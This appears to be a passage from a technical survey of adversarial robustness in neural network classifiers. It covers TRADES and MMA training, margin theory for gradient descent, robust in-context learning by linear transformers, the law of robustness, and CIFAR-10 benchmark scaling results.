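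3. Change the network's weights to reduce the ordinary loss plus 1/λ times the disagreement between the two outputs.

Ordinary adversarial training compares the network's output on the perturbed input with the true label. The TRADES penalty compares it with the network's output on the clean input, so only the first term of the TRADES loss corrects mistakes on clean data. Because the penalty does not use labels, unlabelled data can also help estimate it.

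Increasing the weight 1/λ shifts the priority in training from standard accuracy to an output that stays constant around each input. In the earlier example of alternating intervals, a weight near zero leads to the Bayes classifier and a very large weight leads to the constant rule. Zhang and colleagues found that this shift was gradual in networks trained on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

| Weight 1/λ | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
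|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the same increase in the weight raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point.

With a larger CIFAR-10 network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 47.0% for an earlier adversarially trained network of the same design. Its standard accuracy was 2.4 points lower. With a weight of 1, TRADES beat the earlier network by 1.3 points in standard accuracy and 2.1 in robust accuracy, so part of its advantage in robustness did not come from giving up standard accuracy. An entry based on TRADES won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions.

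### MMA training: a separate budget for each example

TRADES and ordinary adversarial training use one budget for all examples. Ding and colleagues argue that a single budget fits poorly when some examples are much closer to the boundary than others, and that training should enlarge each example's own margin.

Adding the shortest successful perturbation, δ*, to an input x gives a point on the decision boundary. If a small change in the weights makes the score at that point favor the correct class more, the boundary moves away from x and the margin grows. Ding and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of the margin with respect to the weights is proportional to the gradient of the loss at x + δ*. Their training method can therefore increase the margin by finding this point and reducing the loss there.

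By the same reasoning, if a fixed budget equals an example's current margin, an update that lowers the worst-case loss also increases the margin. If the budget is smaller than the margin, the update increases only a lower bound on the margin, and if it is larger, only an upper bound. Suppose a worst-case perturbation of size t leaves an example with the following scores under three possible rules.

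| Score after a perturbation of size t | Margin | Worst score, budget 0.5 | Worst score, budget 1 | Worst score, budget 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − t | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 1.6 − 2t | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.5 − 0.6t | 0.83 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

A network that starts with the first rule has a margin of 1. Training at a budget of 0.5 can move it to the second rule, and training at a budget of 2 can move it to the third. Both moves shrink the margin. Training at the smaller budget keeps the margin above 0.5, but training at the larger one doesn't guarantee this. At a budget of 1, neither move would improve the worst score.

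MMA training works as follows:

1. Separate the examples in each batch that the network gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. For each correct example, run an attack with the perturbation length stored from the last visit. Then search along the direction it found for the point where the output changes, and store the new length.
3. Reduce the ordinary loss on all examples, giving extra weight to those the network gets wrong. For correct examples whose margin is below a chosen cap, also reduce the loss at the boundary point.

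The attack finds δ* only approximately. Ding and colleagues added the ordinary loss on correctly classified examples because, without that term, the training loss became so flat around the inputs that the attack worked poorly.

They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks.

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% |
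| Adversarial training, budget 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% |
| Adversarial training, budget 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% |
| The same, with the budget raised gradually from zero | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% |
| MMA training, cap 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 52.9% | 18.2% |

Adversarial training at 24/255 did little better than guessing among the ten classes. Gradually raising the budget prevented this failure, as expected from the argument about budgets above the margin. MMA training with a cap of 32/255 lost little standard accuracy. In a separate ℓ2 experiment, MMA training left 20.4% of sampled training images with a margin below 0.05, compared with 37.8% for adversarial training at a budget of 2.5. But TRADES had higher robust accuracy averaged over all the budgets tested, and MMA training was ahead of it only at 16/255 and above.

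By 2024, according to Tsilivis and colleagues, progress on robustness benchmarks had stagnated, and the remaining gains came mainly from training on very large amounts of synthetic data. In their experiments with deep networks, as in their linear simulations, the choice of training algorithm affected robustness more as the perturbation budget grew.

### Why ordinary training can choose a small margin

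Gradient descent without an adversary can favour small margins in neural networks, even though it finds the maximum-margin rule among linear classifiers. Theoretical results show this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, each of which computes max(0, w·x + b). The network adds the neurons' outputs with positive or negative weights.

Suppose such a network already classifies every training example correctly. Lyu and Li, and later Ji and Telgarsky, proved that gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps then drives the direction of its parameters θ towards a stationary point of the problem

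minimise ‖θ‖2 subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every example i

For a linear rule, this is the support vector machine. In a network, θ contains the weights and biases of all the neurons, and small parameters don't guarantee a large distance from the inputs to the boundary.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) studies training inputs of length √d that are almost perpendicular to one another. Suppose d = 10,000 and there are 2,500 exactly perpendicular examples of length 100, half from each class. A network in the style of the paper's construction gives each example x_i its own neuron, with weights 2x_i/d and a bias of −1. That neuron equals 1 at its own example and 0 at all the others, and the adversary needs an ℓ2 budget of 50 to change any output.

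A much smaller network uses one neuron for all the positives and one for all the negatives. Each neuron's weights are the sum of the inputs in its class, divided by d. This network also gives every training example a score of 1 on the correct side, but its margin is only 2, because the effects of small steps along every training input add up when a perturbation combines them. When the layers are scaled to make the parameters as small as possible, the squared length of θ is about 1.4 for this network and about 5,000 for the robust one. Minimising ‖θ‖2 therefore strongly favours the network with the smaller margin.

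Vardi and colleagues prove that the problem affects every stationary point, at any network width. A single vector, proportional to the sum of the y_i x_i, fools the network on every training example when subtracted from the positives and added to the negatives. When the examples are nearly perpendicular and their number is close to the dimension d, the vector's length stays bounded as d grows, although a network with a margin of order √d exists. The vector depends only on the training data, so it also works against other networks trained on the same data. Practitioners had already observed perturbations that work on many inputs and against many networks.

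The theorem requires fewer examples than dimensions, or at least a limit on how many examples have a score of exactly 1 on the correct side. In experiments, the same perturbation also changed the labels of almost all examples in much larger datasets. The result concerns ordinary training and does not show that adversarial training fails in the same way.

Frei and colleagues also found settings in which gradient descent converges to networks with unnecessarily small margins, as Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) recount in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*. Min and Vidal showed that changing the activation can avoid this. They proved that, for clustered data and networks with one hidden layer, gradient descent with infinitesimal steps finds a robust network when the ReLU is replaced with a polynomial version, which raises the ReLU's output to a power.

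The perpendicular example suggests why raising the activation to a power helps. A neuron shared by 1,250 examples has a cosine of only 0.028 with each one. For weights and inputs of unit length, its outputs over those examples add up to 35, compared with 1 for a neuron dedicated to a single example, so sharing is efficient. If the activation cubes the output, the shared total drops to 0.028 while the dedicated neuron still gives 1, so keeping the parameters small favours separate neurons.

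Gradient descent may converge to the best margin too slowly to be useful. Smorodinsky and colleagues analyse two ReLU neurons trained on two points, −1 with label −1 and 1 with label +1. Ordinary training converges to the best boundary, which is at 0, but for almost every starting point the distance left after t steps shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, the same rate as for linear rules.

The boundary's position is a ratio whose numerator approaches a constant set by the starting weights and whose denominator grows like ln t. If the constant and the step size are both 1, the boundary is still about 0.07 from the best position after a million steps and 0.04 after a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, because this small one could appear inside them.

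### Guarantees for adversarially trained networks

Li and Telgarsky proved in 2023 that, for general distributions, adversarial training can bring the robust risk of a network with one hidden layer close to the lowest value any rule can reach. Their proof assumes that the adversary always finds the worst perturbation and that training stops early, while the weights are still near their starting values. In practice, attacks only approximate the worst perturbation, and training usually moves the weights much farther.

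In *The Curse of Overparametrization in Adversarial Training*, Hassani and Javanmard (2022) studied the effect of network width in a random features model, a simpler network in which the first layer has fixed random weights and training changes only the output layer. They derived an exact formula for the robust error when the sample size, dimension and width grow in proportion, and found that a very wide network can have a higher robust error after adversarial training than a narrower one. Their model predicts a number instead of a class, so the result applies only indirectly to classifiers.

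### Transformers that learn the robust rule from examples

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can learn a task in context, meaning that they use labelled examples supplied with a new input to predict its label, without changing their parameters. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, October 2026) shows that adversarial training across many tasks can teach a simplified transformer to apply the optimal robust classifier to a task it has never seen. The simplified transformer uses linear attention, which omits the usual step of converting attention scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

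Each task has two equally common Gaussian classes. All tasks share the same mean μ and covariance Σ, except that each applies its own random rotation to the inputs. The adversary can perturb only the new input, with an ℓ2 budget ε below ‖μ‖2, and the labelled examples stay clean. Apart from the rotation, the optimal robust weights are

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖2 = ε

and I is the identity matrix. The number τ acts like extra noise of equal variance in every coordinate, and it grows with the budget. In the earlier Gaussian example with μ = (1, 1), variances 1 and 1/4, and a budget of 0.745, τ is 1/2.

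The transformer must compute these weights from the examples. Stacking layers lets it multiply by the covariance repeatedly, so L layers can form combinations of μ, Σμ and so on up to Σ^(L−1)μ. In the example, the optimal weights equal (14μ − 8Σμ)/9, so two layers are enough. In general, Kumano proves that r layers are enough, where r is the number of distinct eigenvalues of Σ (variances along its principal axes), counting only those for axes along which μ has a nonzero component.

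With at least r layers and a smooth convex loss such as the logistic loss, the parameters that minimise the worst-case training loss give a robust risk above the optimum by an amount of order

1/√T + 1/N

where T is the number of training tasks and N the number of labelled examples per task. The constants can depend on the dimension and the depth. The theorem assumes that training finds the best parameters. Kumano proves that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps gets there only for two layers, r of at most 2, and training restricted to one matrix in the last layer.

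If r is at least 2 and the budget is positive, ordinary training never reaches the optimal robust risk, even with unlimited tasks and examples. Adversarial training keeps the standard risk above the Bayes risk by a fixed amount. If r = 1, the Bayes classifier and the optimal robust classifier are the same, so neither gap occurs. In the example, r is 2, so with unlimited data ordinary training would produce the Bayes classifier and adversarial training would produce the optimal robust classifier.

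In-context learning also has the data requirement that Schmidt and colleagues found for ordinary learning. When the dimension d is high, robust prediction can need on the order of √d labelled examples where standard prediction needs only one.

Kumano's simulations used 100 dimensions, r = 10 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.8. With 1,000 training tasks and 1,000 examples per task, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 45.1% to 77.6% and lowered standard accuracy from 98.4% to 94.0%. Two layers came close to the optimum, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary.

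The unseen tasks in the theorem are rotations of the training tasks, so the theorem does not cover tasks with a different mean or covariance. Kumano tested the idea more broadly on photographs, using six-layer transformers with ordinary attention and image classes that were absent from training. The adversary perturbed a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels.

| Image dataset | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
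|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 77.4% | 27.6% | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Caltech-256 | 78.0% | 23.8% | 74.6% | 62.4% |

The loss of standard accuracy on Tiny ImageNet was about three times that on Caltech-256, while the gain in robust accuracy was smaller.

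## Model capacity and the measured cost of robustness, 2020 to 2026

Adversarial training has usually lowered the standard accuracy of neural networks, but larger networks trained on more data might lose less. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a theoretical reason to expect this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They proved that fitting noisy labels with a smooth function takes far more parameters than fitting them without requiring smoothness.

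### The law of robustness

Suppose a model with p adjustable parameters computes a score f(x), and the training set has n examples in d dimensions with labels between −1 and 1. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of f in the ℓ2 norm, so that a score of 1 guarantees a margin of at least 1/L. If the model fits the training labels more closely than their noise level, then with high probability

L ≥ constant × √(nd/p)

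up to logarithmic factors. About n parameters are usually enough to fit n labels, but L is then at least of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters. For the 60,000 MNIST training images, which have 784 pixels each, a model with 60,000 parameters has an L of order 28 or more. A constant L takes about 47 million parameters.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The labels are noisy, so even the best prediction at each input leaves a positive average squared error. The model's training error is below that level by a fixed amount.
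- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small L is nearly constant on most of them. Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- A small change in the parameters changes the score only slightly, and no parameter is extremely large.

The core of the proof bounds the probability that a single function f, fixed before the data are drawn, fits the whole dataset. If the labels are coin flips, f must equal 1 on about half of the inputs and −1 on the rest to fit them. At least one of these values differs from the mean of f by 1 or more, so by isoperimetry f takes that value with probability at most about exp(−d/L²), ignoring constants. About n/2 independent examples require that value, so f fits the whole dataset with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²).

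With N candidate functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times the chance for a single function. A fine grid over p parameters makes ln N about p, up to logarithmic factors. If p is well below nd/L², almost certainly no candidate fits, which restates the law.

About nd parameters are also enough. A simple model can store all n inputs and labels and put a smooth bump of height y_i around each input x_i. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are far enough apart that no bump reaches another training input. The model therefore fits every label with a constant L, even when the labels are coin flips and carry no information about new inputs.

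The law therefore limits how smoothly a model can memorise noise, but it doesn't limit accurate classification in general. Two well-separated classes without label noise may need only a linear rule with d + 1 parameters. Bubeck and Sellke note that the law also doesn't apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. A large L doesn't imply small margins either, because the score may be steepest far from the data.

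Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law of robustness, so the law needs a limit on parameter size for such networks. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026), Shmalo proved that the law holds without this limit for two-layer networks whose activation is piecewise linear, such as ReLU. With m neurons and n training examples, the Lipschitz constant L is at least of order √(n/m), up to one logarithmic factor, so keeping L constant as n grows requires about one neuron per example. Each ReLU neuron puts a kink in the score along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A small L therefore keeps every kink small, even when the weights are large.

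The factor d depends more heavily on the input distribution. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) replaces isoperimetry with a weaker condition that allows heavier tails, such as those of the Laplace distribution. The original bound still holds when p is at most about 61n, up to logarithmic factors. For larger models, the bound weakens to order n√d/p, so it requires only about n√d parameters for a constant L. For MNIST, that is 1.7 million instead of 47 million. Peter notes that Wu, Huang and Zhang had obtained a bound of order √(n/p), without the factor d, for inputs with an arbitrary distribution on a bounded region.

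Bubeck and Sellke also made what they called a highly speculative estimate for real images, taking d as the number of dimensions along which the images effectively vary. For MNIST they put d between 15 and 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, adversarial training on MNIST had begun to work at about 200,000 parameters and kept improving up to about 3 million.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, which has 14 million images, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Robustly trained networks at the time had 0.1 to 1 billion, and they suggested that this might be why no robust ImageNet model existed yet. But they also cited an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to 560 million parameters, within the range of existing networks.

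### Average distance in place of smoothness

The Lipschitz constant is a poor measure of robustness for classifiers. The predicted label jumps at the decision boundary, and doubling the score doubles its Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, which it calls class stability.

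Their theorem covers a finite set of N rules with p = ln N, where p is at least n, and again assumes isoperimetry. Suppose a rule's training error is below the lowest risk of any rule in the set by a fixed amount. Then, with high probability,

average distance ≤ constant × √(p/(nd))

apart from a second term of order 1/√d. With p about n, the average distance is at most of order 1/√d. A constant average distance again takes p of order nd.

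Networks with continuous parameters need a stricter measure, because nearly equal parameters can give opposite rules. The scores 0.001 tanh(x) and −0.001 tanh(x) never differ by more than 0.002, but they have opposite signs everywhere except at zero. Von Berg and colleagues therefore use the average absolute score divided by L, which is never more than the average distance.

Isoperimetry alone limits the average distance from inputs to the decision boundary. Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 in 784 dimensions are, on average, only about 0.03 from a hyperplane through the centre. In d dimensions, any rule that gives each label to half of the inputs has an average distance of at most order 1/√d, however many parameters it has. Under a single isoperimetric distribution, a rule whose average distance stays constant as d grows must give almost all inputs the same label, with small islands of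 the other label around some training examples. Well-separated classes need a mixture of such distributions, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to these mixtures.

Their experiments used ordinary training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with network widths from 128 to 2,048 and training accuracy of at least 99%. They estimated each distance with ℓ2 attacks of length up to 2. The average distance rose with width and then levelled off, as test accuracy did. This fits the theory but doesn't test whether the threshold is nd parameters. The fully connected networks reached only about 50% test accuracy on CIFAR-10.

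The trend did not always hold in a simulation with Gaussian inputs in 784 dimensions. At small variances the average distance rose with width and then levelled off, but at larger variances it fell for the widest networks. More parameters may therefore be necessary but not sufficient for robustness. Peter reports that Bombari and colleagues proved in 2023 that random features models remain non-robust at every size, by their measure of sensitivity.

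### Images with a known Bayes classifier

If the Bayes classifier for a set of images is robust, the distribution cannot be the cause of a trained network's vulnerability. Nobody knows the Bayes classifier for real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, made synthetic images for which they could compute it. They fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each class and drew new images from the fitted models, creating 12 two-class problems with faces, such as smiling or not smiling, and three with digits. The images were somewhat blurred but varied, and the Bayes classifier's standard accuracy was close to 100%.

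Each dataset had two versions. In the symmetric version, all the Gaussians had the same small variance in the directions in which images of a class barely vary. In the asymmetric version, each class also had one component with a much larger variance, centred near the mean of all the data. For male and female faces, the average ℓ2 perturbation needed to change the Bayes classifier's output was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. Perturbations below 1.5 were almost invisible on the faces, and those of about 3 were noticeable.

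A one-dimensional example shows why asymmetry matters. Suppose two equally common classes are both centred at 0, the positives with standard deviation 0.01 and the negatives with standard deviation 1. The positive density falls so steeply that the Bayes classifier outputs +1 only within 0.03 of zero.

| Rule, at a budget of 0.1 | Standard risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier, +1 within 0.03 of zero | 1.3% | 55% |
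| +1 within 0.13 of zero | 5.2% | 9.2% |

Almost every positive example lies within 0.03 of the Bayes boundary, yet widening the +1 region prevents most attacks from succeeding and lowers standard accuracy by four points. If the Bayes classifier is vulnerable, the distribution causes some trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but that trade-off may be small.

Richardson and Weiss then trained convolutional networks on the symmetric datasets. In all 15 cases, the network was accurate but vulnerable, even though the Bayes classifier was robust. They compared four classifiers on the smiling faces, using an iterative attack that searches for the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation.

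| Classifier | Average ℓ2 perturbation needed |
|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 3.14 |
| Support vector machine with a radial kernel | 2.23 |
| Convolutional network | 0.86 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.58 |

A support vector machine with a radial kernel can draw curved boundaries, and with a suitable kernel width it learned a robust rule from the same images. The sample therefore contained enough information to find one. Making the convolutional networks wider or deeper, or training them on up to a million images, did not make them noticeably more robust. Training them with TRADES, which penalises boundary risk, made them more robust but lowered their standard accuracy. Neither the distribution nor a shortage of data explains that loss on these datasets.

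Real photographs may be closer to the asymmetric version. The experiment proves that ordinary training can miss a robust and accurate rule, but not that such a rule exists for CIFAR-10.

### Benchmark scores and scaling

The standard benchmarks have more than two classes, so their scores apply to the binary theory only by analogy. On CIFAR-10, an attack succeeds if it produces any of the nine wrong labels. All CIFAR-10 scores below use an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Unless stated otherwise, the robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

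The best published robust accuracy in 2023 was about 71%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues raised it to 73.71%, with a standard accuracy of 93.68%. They trained a very large network with the TRADES loss on 500 million samples, mostly synthetic images from generative models.

In the 2018 experiments of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training at the same budget lowered standard accuracy by 12.6 points. The 2024 network scored about 6 points below the best ordinary classifiers, which exceed 99%. The two gaps are not strictly comparable because the 2024 network differs from the best ordinary classifiers in design and training data. Still, much of the loss measured in 2018 was avoidable at this budget.

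To see how far growth could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. They fitted the test loss with

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. They let E and B depend on the quality of the synthetic images. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become. With perfect synthetic images, it corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, measured with a 40-step gradient attack that typically gives scores about one point higher than AutoAttack.

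They estimated that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation used for their best network, so the plateau is extrapolated from far smaller computations. It also applies to only one family of networks and one training method, and a better method could have a higher limit.

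### Explanations for the remaining gap

A shortage of parameters is a weak explanation for poor robustness on CIFAR-10. The dataset has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million, and the leading network of 2023 already had 267 million parameters. Adversarially trained networks also withstand attacks on nearly all of their training images and fail mainly on new ones. Capacity could still matter in a way the law of robustness does not cover, since Li, Jin and colleagues proved that robustness on new data can require far more parameters than robustness on training data.

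The evidence for a shortage of data is stronger. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images than the 267-million-parameter network, using the same total computation. The smaller network reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point higher than the larger one. Better synthetic images also lowered the loss at every level of computation. But the fitted curve flattens, so more data of the same kind would bring smaller and smaller gains.

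The training method could also be at fault, as it was on the symmetric synthetic images. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) prevented the training adversary from perturbing pixels that a person or another network marks as important for recognising the object. They trained at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and tested with AutoAttack at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. They report higher standard accuracy with robust accuracy maintained or improved, and the largest gains at small budgets. The restriction also weakens the training adversary, so part of the effect may resemble training with a smaller budget.

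Some of the error may come from the test itself, if a perturbation within the budget changes what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network.

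If people classified all the other perturbed images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This is weak evidence that changed labels cause the plateau, because the attack targeted the network rather than the people, only three people took part, and they misclassified some of the images even before perturbation.

The invalid images weaken the argument based on the distances between image classes. On CIFAR-10 those distances are several times the usual budget, yet a perturbation within the budget can make people see a different class. Both can be true because a sample of photographs may contain no natural image near the altered one. Under the fixed-label definition of robust risk, a classifier that agrees with people about such an image still makes an error.

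Changed labels account for only part of the gap. The best network's robust risk of 26.3% consists of a standard risk of 6.3% and a boundary risk of 20.0%. The invalid images, which no longer showed their original class by the study's criterion, make up 7.3% of the test set. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. The other 1,902 images that the network misclassified, 19% of the test set, still met the criterion.
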